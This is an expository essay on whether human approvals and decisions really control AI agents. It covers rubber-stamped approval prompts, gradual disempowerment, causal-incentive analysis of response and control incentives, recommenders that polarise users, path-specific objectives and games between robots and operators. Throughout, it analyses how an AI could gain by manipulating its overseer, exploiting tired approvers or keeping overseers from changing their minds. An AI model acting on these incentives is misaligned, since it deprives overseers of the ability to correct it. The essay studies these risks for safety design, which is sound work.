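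In an ordinary session, a refusal would have stopped the command, so the outcome depends on the human's decision and the condition for control holds. But the decision no longer depends on the danger, because the human approves whatever appears. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. These facts less easily explain the decline within a session. Users do seem to pay attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

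Yan found a similar pattern among 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never"). The rule-writers blocked less overreach than either of the other groups, and 20 percentage points less than those who decided on each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them.

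People also remove their own decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts too uninformative to judge, such as a request to run a script without saying what it would do. With automatic approval, users no longer make a decision about each action, so there is none to test, though they may still be able to interrupt the agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than others do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking every step, which would explain the data at least as well as a simple decline in oversight.

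Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires, and that training could make this worse. If developers treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of success, agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The research they review supports the claim about attention and skill better than the claim about training, which they present as a possibility.

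### Gradual disempowerment

The same mechanisms could work on a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. They say people now keep these systems roughly in line with human interests explicitly, through actions such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaces people as workers and decision-makers, the implicit influence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the explicit influence to disappear too. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that resisted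 replacing people would lose to their competitors.

Part of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues describes compensation on a large scale. Let H be a whole workforce's decision whether to strike. Today, a strike reduces production. If AI labour can fill every gap, production stays the same either way, and H becomes causally idle for output even though the right to strike is intact. One voter or worker rarely changes a national outcome alone even now, so the argument mainly concerns a loss of collective control.

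*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on argument, and there is little direct evidence for its conclusion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and criticises one in which people hand over decisions without ever challenging the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues' answer is that pressures in one system undermine resistance in another, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence the state. How strong those pressures would be is an open empirical question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but it considered only AI systems that actively resist oversight, not the passive route in which people delegate decisions until intervention becomes impractical.

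*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't say why. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written and later regretted it, but their decisions weren't causally idle, because they could have changed the text or not sent it.

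### When people want their decisions absorbed

A causally idle decision isn't always bad for the person who made it. Someone who types the wrong number into a heating system may be glad if it keeps the room at the usual temperature. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. If such a check ran after the human's approval and could override it, the approval would be idle for those 800 commands, and most users would probably be pleased.

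An observer may be unable to tell a mistake from a change of mind. In the prediction example, the operator departs from habit in one run out of twenty. Some of those departures may be slips, which the operator would like the AI to correct, and others may be responses to something unusual that the operator noticed. An AI that acts on the operator's habit overrides both kinds of departure.

Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the existential danger is permanently losing the means to revise what AI systems do, rather than AI doing tasks that people used to do. Both suggest that a decision can safely be causally idle if some higher-level decision is not.

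In the allotment example, suppose the human also chooses a target S and the AI adds A = S − H units, so that the total is Y = S. The allotment H is still idle, but the human can get any total within the AI's means by changing the target, and mistakes in the allotment no longer affect the total. Similarly, when the target and the disturbance both varied at random in Kennaway's simulations, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and −0.031 with the disturbance. An AI that compensates for disturbances therefore gives more reliable control to a human who sets the target, but takes control away from one whose decision enters as a disturbance.

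The target needs the same scrutiny as the allotment. If the human changes the target from 10 to 12 and the AI still keeps the total at 10, the target is idle too, and no human decision in the model changes the total. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could leave people with a formal veto they can never actually use, because managing the few people who hold the veto need not harm anyone's welfare.

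## Would an AI want to respond to the human's decision, or to influence it?

The examples so far have assumed a policy for the AI. But a system trained to maximise some utility will tend towards policies that score well on it. If we know the utility and the causal structure, we can often tell in advance whether the AI has reason to respond to the human's decision.

Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams, originally an aid to human decisions, to predict what a trained system will do. Of the four concepts they analyse, value of information and response incentives concern what the AI reacts to, while value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what it could gain by changing something. For each concept they prove a graphical criterion, a test that requires the diagram but no numbers.

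A small example shows how much the numbers still matter. An AI makes a choice A to continue or stop a task whose quality G is equally likely to be good or bad. Its utility U is +1 if it continues a good task, −1 if it continues a bad one, and 0 if it stops. The AI sees the human's verdict H ("continue" or "stop"), which is right with probability q, and its own evidence E, which is right with probability 0.8. Their errors are independent. The diagram has arrows from G to H, E and U, from H and E to A, and from A to U.

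A policy that follows a source with accuracy r continues a good task with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r, so it earns

$$\tfrac12 r - \tfrac12 (1-r) = r - \tfrac12.$$

Following its own evidence earns the AI 0.3, and following the human earns it q − 0.5.

### Value of information

A variable X has value of information if the best policy that can observe X earns more than the best policy that can't:

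$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \text{ with the arrow } X \to A \;>\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \text{ without it.}$$

The definition applies only to variables that aren't downstream of the decision, since otherwise the new arrow would create a loop. As long as q is above one half, an AI that sees both H and E does best to follow the more accurate of the two, which earns max(q, 0.8) − 0.5. With q = 0.9 the AI earns 0.4, against 0.3 without the human, so the verdict is worth 0.1. With q = 0.7 it earns 0.3 either way, so the verdict is worth nothing.

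The graphical criterion relies on d-separation, a rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once some variables are known. Information can travel against the arrows as well as along them. A path between two variables is blocked in either of these cases:

- It contains a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y) whose middle variable W is known.
- It contains a collider (X → W ← Y) where neither W nor anything downstream of W is known.

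Whether a bet on a coin wins is a collider, because it depends on both the bet and how the coin landed. The bet alone gives no information about how the coin landed, but anyone who also learns whether the bet won can work it out. Known variables d-separate two other variables if they block every path between them.

An observation is "nonrequisite" if the AI's decision and its other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision, and "requisite" otherwise. A diagram allows X to have value of information exactly when X would be requisite if the AI observed it. One direction of the proof is easy, because if the other observations block every path, X adds no information about the utility and the AI can ignore it without losing any. The other direction is harder, because a variable can be informative about utility without helping the AI get more of it. Everitt and colleagues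 therefore construct, for any diagram with an open path, a model in which observing X increases the expected utility the AI can achieve.

In the example, the path H ← G → U is open because the AI doesn't observe G, the quality of the task. If it did, G would block the path, and H would be nonrequisite whatever the value of q. The AI would already know everything its utility depends on, so even a very accurate human opinion wouldn't help it.

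### Response incentives

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X, so that some intervention on X would change the AI's decision in some context:

$$\text{for every optimal } \pi \text{ there are } x \text{ and } \varepsilon \text{ with } A_{X=x}(\varepsilon) \neq A(\varepsilon) \text{ in } M_\pi.$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that these interventions come after the policy is fixed, so the AI can't adapt its policy to them.

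A response incentive on a human decision means that an AI can't do as well as possible without heeding the human in at least some context. In the example this depends on q. Suppose the human says "continue" and the evidence says the task is bad. The odds that the task is good are then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{q}{4(1-q)},$$

which exceeds 1 only if q is above 0.8. The case where the human says "stop" and the evidence is favourable is symmetrical. With q = 0.9, every optimal policy follows the human. With q = 0.7, the optimal policy follows the evidence, and the human's decision is causally idle even though the AI sees it every time. With q exactly 0.8 the two sources are equally good, some optimal policy ignores the human, and so there is no response incentive.

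If q falls below 0.2, the AI has a response incentive again, because the decisions of a human who is nearly always wrong are informative. The optimal AI then does the opposite of what the human decides. So a response incentive is a reason to react to the human's decision, but not necessarily to obey it.

The sharp threshold at 0.8 comes from treating all the AI's evidence as equally strong. Suppose instead that the evidence is certain in half of the runs and 60 per cent accurate in the other half, and that the AI knows which kind it has. The AI's average accuracy is still 0.8, but a human with q = 0.7 now decides what happens in every run with weak evidence. So the AI has a response incentive even though the human is less accurate overall.

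Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), reviews cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal with the same pattern. The AI assists a human and has to learn the human's values by observing that person. It has an incentive to follow a human who gives optimal instructions, but it may ignore a less rational human, or ignore good instructions if it started with inaccurate beliefs. The second failure is more worrying, because people most need to be able to correct an AI when its beliefs are wrong.

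The test for response incentives starts by deleting the arrow into the decision from every nonrequisite observation, which gives the graph's minimal reduction. The diagram allows a response incentive on X exactly when the minimal reduction still has a directed path from X to the decision. This is because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations, and X can affect that policy's decision only through an observation whose arrow remains.

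An AI can have an incentive to respond to X without observing X. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender has no effect on grades. The minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the path from race through high school. The predictor may therefore have an incentive to respond to race, although observing race directly would give it no new information about grades. Similarly, an AI that responds to a human's decision also responds to whatever influences that decision.

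A designer can give an AI a reason to respond by making its utility depend directly on the human's decision. Suppose the AI receives a penalty for continuing after the human says "stop". This adds an arrow from H to U, which no observation can block. With q = 0.7, if the human says "stop" and the evidence is favourable, the task is good with probability 12/19. Continuing is then worth 5/19, or about 0.26, so any larger penalty makes the AI stop. The more the AI knows, the larger the penalty needs to be. If it can see the quality of the task, continuing a good one is worth 1, so the penalty must exceed 1.

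### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the AI would earn more by choosing how that variable works. Formally, the AI may replace the variable's function with any function g of the same inputs, and the question is whether

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g}].$$

The diagram allows this exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable X to the utility. Changing X can't matter unless it affects the utility, and a path through an observation the AI can ignore doesn't count.

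With q = 0.7, the human's verdict has value of control but no value of information. If the AI could make the verdict always correct, it would get 0.5 instead of 0.3, but it can't do so in this diagram because no path leads from A to H. So an AI won't necessarily try to influence something that has value of control. Carey and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier version of the concept, which implied that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

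The instrumental control incentive covers only what the AI can influence. It exists on X if, for every optimal policy and some set of observations the AI may face, there is an alternative decision a such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{X_{a}} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U \mid \text{observations}].$$

Here $U_{X_a}$ is the utility if the AI decides as it does but X takes the value it would have had under a. The allotment example used the same kind of nested counterfactual to separate the human's direct and indirect effects. *Incentives from a causal perspective* suggests picturing the AI with two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything else, and asking whether the first copy affects utility.

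The criterion is a directed path from the AI's decision A through X to a utility. Both parts of the path are necessary, because A can't change X without a path from A to X, and X can't change the utility without a path from X to the utility. If there is a complete path, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which each variable on it copies the one before, so the AI's decision reaches the utility through X.

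Suppose first that the AI chooses what to tell the human and then does what the human decides. The human is right 60 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent of the time after an honest briefing. Briefing the human earns the AI 0.4. If the AI gave the briefing but the human decided as they would have without it, the AI would earn 0.1. Because the two figures differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision.

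The AI that is penalised for overriding "stop" also has an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision, in this case to remove the human's objections. With q = 0.7 and a penalty of 0.3, it continues only when the human and the evidence both favour continuing, which gives it a utility of 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25. If it could talk the human out of ever saying "stop", it would follow its evidence alone and get 0.3. The penalty therefore gives the AI a reason to influence the human's order as well as a reason to obey it. The concept of an instrumental control incentive doesn't distinguish informing the human from manipulating them, because in both cases the AI raises its utility by changing what the human decides.

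The definition also counts some influence that the AI would rather not have. Suppose an AI can do a job quickly or slowly. Quick work earns it 3 points but annoys the operator, which loses it 1 point. Slow work earns 0 and annoys nobody. The AI works quickly and ends up with 2 points. It would have earned 3 if the operator's mood had stayed as it would have been under slow work, so by the definition it has an instrumental control incentive on the mood, even though it doesn't work quickly in order to annoy the operator.

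Definitions of intention draw this distinction. Under the definition Carey adopts from earlier work, an agent intends to influence X, roughly, if some worse policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one had the influence on X been guaranteed anyway. Here the worse policy is to work slowly, which would earn only −1 with an annoyed operator, so the annoyance is unintended. The path criterion can't separate the two concepts because intention requires the same path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

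### The content recommender

The best-known application of these ideas is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Because opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its utility, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the clicks of more emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the system could gain by making users more emotional.

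For example, suppose the system first shows either a calm post, which the user clicks with probability 0.6, or an angry one, which the user clicks with probability 0.5. The user then clicks a second post with probability 0.5 if their opinions are unchanged, or 0.9 if the angry post has polarised them. Showing the calm post first yields 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 expected clicks, and showing the angry post first yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the system shows the angry post.

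Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to do it. In the numerical example, this makes the angry post worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the system chooses the calm one. In a later version, Carey bases the reward on the clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that change nobody's opinions. Those clicks are counterfactual, so no experiment can measure them without further assumptions about how opinions affect behaviour.

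Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman object that the redesigned system may still manipulate its users. Suppose the angry post also changes the user's habits, such as which accounts they follow. In the system's data, users with the original opinions have the old habits and click the second post half the time, while users with polarised opinions have new habits and click it 90 per cent of the time. To calculate the value of the angry post, the system has to predict the clicks of a user with original opinions and new habits, but its data includes no such users. Two models fit the data equally well. One explains the clicks by opinions and predicts 0.5, so the redesign works. The other explains them by habits and predicts 0.9, which brings the value of the angry post back up to 1.4.

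The theorem still holds despite this objection, since the path to the reward now runs through habits and there is still no path through opinions. But the designer wanted to protect the user, and the redesign does so only if nothing else carries the same information as the protected variable. The designer could hold habits at their original value too, but would have to think of them first. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead training the click model on posts offered individually, so that no earlier post could have changed the user. That would block both routes in the example, but it would leave out most of the data a recommender normally collects.

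### Path-specific objectives

The published answer to Armstrong and Gorman comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which generalises the redesign. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The designer trains the AI to maximise only the effect of its action that doesn't pass through the delicate part Z. For a default action ā, the AI chooses a to maximise the expected value of

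$$U_{A=a,\; Z=Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility if it does a but Z turns out as it would have under the default. The designer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how Z changes by itself, or by freezing Z at its present value.

In one example, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the AI can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent that evaluates its actions as if the person stayed on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the same agent takes the short way, so it responds to the delicate variable, the person's position, without using it as a means to get the reward.

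A path-specific objective can let an AI respond to a human's decision without giving it an incentive to influence that decision. This looks attractive because an AI shouldn't engineer what people decide, but it can also leave the AI with no incentive to inform them properly. Carey notes this defect in "causal indifference", a path-specific objective proposed for getting AI systems to accept shutdown. For example, if the AI that could brief its human evaluates the briefing as if the human would decide as they do without one, it expects to earn 0.1 either way, so even a slight penalty for briefing is a reason to say nothing.

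Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive makes the AI safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They link Armstrong and Gorman's problem to this condition, and say earlier methods relied on it without acknowledging it. A counterexample can show that something is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

Their recommender experiment shows that a system with no incentive to change its users can change them anyway. It used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. Because the simulation assumes that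 exposure creates interest, the experiment provides little evidence about how stable real people's preferences are.

### Side effects and impact incentives

The numerical recommender can show the same thing if the user clicks the angry post with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. Under the redesigned reward, the angry post is then worth 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the calm one 1.1, so the system shows the angry post and polarises the user, although it gains nothing from the polarisation. Carey and colleagues originally used the term "control incentive". The 2021 paper changed it to "instrumental control incentive" and states that the concept excludes side effects.

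*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the revised version of the paper by Carey and colleagues, adds a concept that includes them, the impact incentive. The version in Carey's thesis defines it relative to a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy, in at least one context, makes X differ by more than c from the value it would have had under the baseline policy. If the baseline policy is to show the calm post, the redesigned recommender has an impact incentive on opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

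The criterion is also looser, because X and some utility must both be downstream of the decision but needn't lie on the same path. Both conditions are necessary, since no policy can change X if it isn't downstream, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if no utility is downstream. The criterion rarely rules out a variable that the AI can affect.

Designers can discourage side effects by adding an "impact measure", a penalty for moving X away from its baseline. Carey points out that the penalty makes the utility depend on X and so creates an instrumental control incentive where there may have been none. This could be welcome in a recommender meant to shield its users from other people's propaganda. It is risky with a human overseer, because if the baseline is the overseer's present opinion, the AI gains by keeping them from changing their mind, even when they have good reasons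 to.

### More than one decision

These theorems concern diagrams with a single decision. In such a diagram, no variable can have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive. The first requires a path from the variable to the decision, and the second requires a path from the decision to the variable. Together they would form a loop, which these diagrams can't contain. A real AI usually influences the human at one moment and reacts to them at the next, so the diagram needs at least two decisions.

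When an AI makes several decisions, its incentives at one depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9 and 9, with one decision for each digit. If the AI has set the first digit to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it has set the first to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is. The AI therefore has this incentive under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. Likewise, an AI that plans to ignore the human's decision later has no reason to influence it now.

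Carey distinguishes four versions of each incentive, which hold for all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy, optimal or not. If we treat every decision except one as an ordinary variable and the single-decision criterion rules the incentive out, none of the four versions is present.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete criterion for value of information in diagrams where, roughly, the agent remembers enough at each decision to choose well without knowing how it made the earlier ones. Carey extends part of this result to other diagrams, but there is still no complete criterion for them. If several agents adapt to each other, incentives can also arise in ways that the single-agent criteria don't cover.

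### From the graph to the AI's behaviour

When a criterion is satisfied, the diagram "admits" the incentive, which means only that some model with that diagram has it. In the worked example, the diagram admits a response incentive on the human's decision both at q = 0.9 and at q = 0.7, but only the model with q = 0.9 has one. If the required path is missing, however, no model with that diagram can have the incentive. The criteria are therefore better suited to showing that an AI has no incentive to manipulate its overseer than to showing that it has an incentive to listen. Nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it.

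Even a finding of no incentive is only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. Designers often know the relevant structure because they built the system and chose its objective, but two different diagrams can fit the same system. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the reward, its action affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the next state is a side effect and the diagram admits no such incentive, even though the system behaves identically.

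The definitions are also about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. A poorly trained AI may ignore its operator despite having a response incentive, and an AI without one may still obey out of habit learned in training. The analysis becomes more informative as systems get better at maximising their objectives, provided the utility in the diagram is the one they pursue.

Finally, a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so two models that differ only in the penalty for overriding "stop" have the same diagram. With q = 0.7, the AI follows its own evidence in every run if the penalty is 0.2, but stops whenever the human says "stop" if the penalty is 0.3.

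## Should the AI's policy be held fixed when the human's decision is changed?

The question "what if the human had decided otherwise?" has two readings, which Hammond and colleagues distinguish by when the change happens. A post-policy intervention changes the decision after the AI has settled on a policy, so the AI only observes something different. A pre-policy intervention changes the decision before the AI chooses its policy, and the AI knows about the change and can adapt. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes a way to identify agents from data, adds that agents keep their policies after a post-policy intervention even if those policies no longer make sense. The tests of control described so far all use post-policy interventions.

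The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. An AI whose own evidence about its task is right 80 per cent of the time does best to follow a human's verdict on the task only if the human is more accurate than that. If the human is right 90 per cent of the time (q = 0.9), changing any one of the human's verdicts changes whether the task continues.

If the human becomes less reliable before the AI optimises, so that q = 0.7, the best policy is to follow the evidence. The human's later verdicts then have no effect, even the 70 per cent that are right. If the same decline happened after training, the AI would go on following the human, and its expected utility would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Retraining would raise it to 0.3 but remove the human's control.

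### Policies as variables

The mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues can represent both kinds of intervention. Besides the extra parent that holds the rule for each decision (the decision-rule variable), they give every other variable a parameter variable, which sets the probabilities with which it responds to its causes. They call the resulting graph a mechanised graph. In the example, the parameter variable $\Theta_H$ contains the human's accuracy and the decision-rule variable $\Pi_A$ contains the AI's policy. The human's accuracy can affect the AI's action by two routes:

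$$\Theta_H \to H \to A, \qquad \Theta_H \to \Pi_A \to A.$$

A post-policy intervention sets the human's decision $H$ and leaves the AI's policy $\Pi_A$ unchanged. A pre-policy intervention on the human's accuracy sets $\Theta_H$, which changes the human's verdicts and may also change the AI's policy.

The mechanised graph doesn't specify how agents choose their rules, so the modeller adds a rationality relation for each decision. This relation lists the rules the agent might choose, given the parameters and everyone else's rules. Usually these are the best responses, meaning the rules that maximise the agent's expected utility, but the relation can also describe an agent that settles for a good enough result. Several rules may qualify, as they do when the human and the evidence are equally accurate.

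If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response to the others, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own decision rule. A game can have several equilibria, so a causal query has one answer for each equilibrium. We can ask whether the human's decision matters in every equilibrium or in at least one, or report the highest and lowest effects across equilibria.

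The definition of control refers to single contexts, so it needs a structural causal game, which becomes an ordinary structural causal model once every agent has a policy. Policies that involve chance cause a problem because infinitely many functions can produce the same probabilities. Suppose an AI stops or continues at random with equal probability, whatever the human decides. If it tosses one coin per run, the human's decision doesn't affect the outcome. Hammond and colleagues instead assume an independent toss for each thing the agent might observe. The toss for "stop" and the toss for "continue" then differ in half of all contexts, so the decision counts as changing the outcome there, even though the AI ignores it. The average effect is zero under both assumptions, so it is the safer measure for an AI that randomises.

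### The worker and the hiring system

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the two readings with the example of a worker who may go to university and an automated hiring system. As in the stop example, a human decides and a machine responds. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and the hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

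The game has three kinds of equilibrium. The last column applies the definition of control to each, with the job offer as the outcome.

| Worker's policy | Hiring system's policy | Share of contexts where the worker's decision changes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires all non-graduates, and graduates with any probability r | 1 − r |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates, and 80% of non-graduates | 20% |
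| Always goes | Hires all graduates, and non-graduates with any probability r up to 0.6 | 1 − r, so at least 40% |

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the hiring system has no information about the intervention. This is a post-policy intervention, so the hiring system keeps its policy. University costs the worker 1.5 on average. In the first kind of equilibrium, the worker's expected payoff is 5r − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. In the other two kinds, it is 3.5.

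Merely observing that a worker went to university gives different expected payoffs, 3.5 or 4. The observation rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes, and in the mixed equilibrium it shows that the worker is hard-working.

As an example of a pre-policy intervention, suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this before it sets up its hiring system. Education then carries no information about temperament. Hiring a random worker earns the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one costs it 0.5, so the system hires everyone. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, and going to university has no effect on the job offer. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the payoff could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on the equilibrium. The lottery has the same effect as a drop in the human's accuracy, because once the decision stops being informative,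 the firm gains nothing if the system responds to it.

### Which reading fits which question

When the human's decision is a single instruction to a deployed model, the policy should stay fixed. Typing "stop" instead of "continue" changes the model's observation but not its weights. Some recent work on agents also holds the policy fixed. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) defines an intervention on an action as replacing that action and leaving the policy fixed for the rest of the run. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an overseer may replace one pending action of an agent, which then sees the result and continues on its own.

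If people change their behaviour before a developer retrains the model, the pre-policy reading is correct. Mitchell and colleagues warn about a realistic case of this, training on the approvals of tired overseers. An agent rewarded for approval itself might learn which failures its overseers are unlikely to inspect, rather than learn to ignore the overseers, as the AI in the example does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. From the results, a developer could also judge how reliable the approvals are before training on them.

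Suppose an overseer becomes so tired that they approve everything. An AI trained with this overseer never encounters "stop", so its expected utility is the same whatever it would do in response. An optimal policy may therefore either obey or ignore a later "stop".

An AI that re-plans during use falls between these cases. Suppose it records the human's verdicts and follows the human only while more than 80 per cent of them have been right. So far 33 out of 41, or 80.5 per cent, have been right. If one of the 33 had been wrong, the figure would be 78 per cent and the AI would now be ignoring the human. A single verdict can therefore affect many later tasks. The post-policy reading still captures this effect if "policy" means the whole procedure, including how the AI updates its plans, but holding only the current plan fixed hides it.

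The effect of changing a human's decision also depends on what the human does next. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) notes that one intervention can change an agent's later actions and the later opportunities to intervene. It therefore defines the effect of an intervention separately for when further interventions follow at random and when none follow.

### Changes that only some agents know about

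Hammond and colleagues consider interventions that either all agents or no agents know about in advance. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* removes this restriction. It proves that four basic operations are enough to build any causal intervention: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a decision rule or parameter, adding a variable, and removing one.

Each agent may know about a different subset of the changes. The paper proves that the basic operations can always be ordered so that each agent's view of the game matches some stage of the sequence. To find the outcome, we solve the game at each stage, fix the policies of the agents who don't know about any later changes, and then apply the next changes. This method can describe a company that tells its AI agent about a new approval rule but leaves the monitoring system on its old policy. It can also describe a false announcement,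 as a change that is reversed after one agent responds to it.

Making a reward more generous can lead to a worse outcome if only some agents know about the change. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners normally defect and serve two years each. Suppose the authorities decide to free both if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Alice now sees two equilibria and picks one at random, while Bob defects as before. If Alice cooperates, she serves five years and Bob serves none, so the expected total rises from 4 years to 4.5.

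### When each side responds to the other

Changing the human's rule in advance can also create control. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that can fetch an item at once or ask the operator first. If it asks, the operator can let it proceed or stop it. The robot's sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent. A safe retrieval has a payoff of 430 and a dangerous one −840, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't prevent the retrieval, so the robot doesn't ask.

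If the robot's policy is held fixed, the operator's decision has no effect, because the robot never asks. But suppose the operator treats any question as a sign of danger and stops the robot whenever it asks, and the robot knows that an operator with these values would do so. The robot assigns probability 0.5 to the operator having these values, so in the dangerous case it expects to gain 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 by asking. It therefore asks, and the operator stops it.

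In game theory, a commitment is a rule that one player fixes in advance and the other can see. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* represents a commitment as an intervention on a decision-rule variable. In one of the paper's examples, a player raises their payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to an action that would otherwise always be the worse choice, because the commitment changes what the other player does.

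People might respond to an AI's policy in the same way, but they can rarely observe it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which designs a robot's objective to preserve human power, therefore lets people respond to what the robot has done so far but not to its policy. In a mechanised graph, this means leaving out the arrow from the AI's decision rule to the human's and keeping the arrows from the AI's past actions to the human's later decisions. The robot can then plan against a given model of human behaviour without solving for an equilibrium. This seems realistic for ordinary users, who learn what a system does by using it. It fits less well when a company announces a new policy and people adjust before seeing it in action, unless the modeller includes the announcement in the situation people observe.

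### Several equilibria

If people and AI systems respond to each other's policies, control may hold in one equilibrium and fail in another. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* moves the hiring example to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working. In the three equilibria without randomisation, the hiring system hires everyone, only graduates, and only non-graduates, respectively. The worker gets the job in all three, but the worker's decision has no effect on the offer in the first and determines it in the other two.

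The control in those two equilibria is fragile. Everyone in EffortVille is hard-working, so the firm loses 1 by rejecting anyone when it could have gained 3. The hiring system's policy is a best response only because no worker makes the choice that would lead to a rejection. If we require the firm to do what is best for it even in situations that never arise, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the worker's decision doesn't affect whether they are hired.

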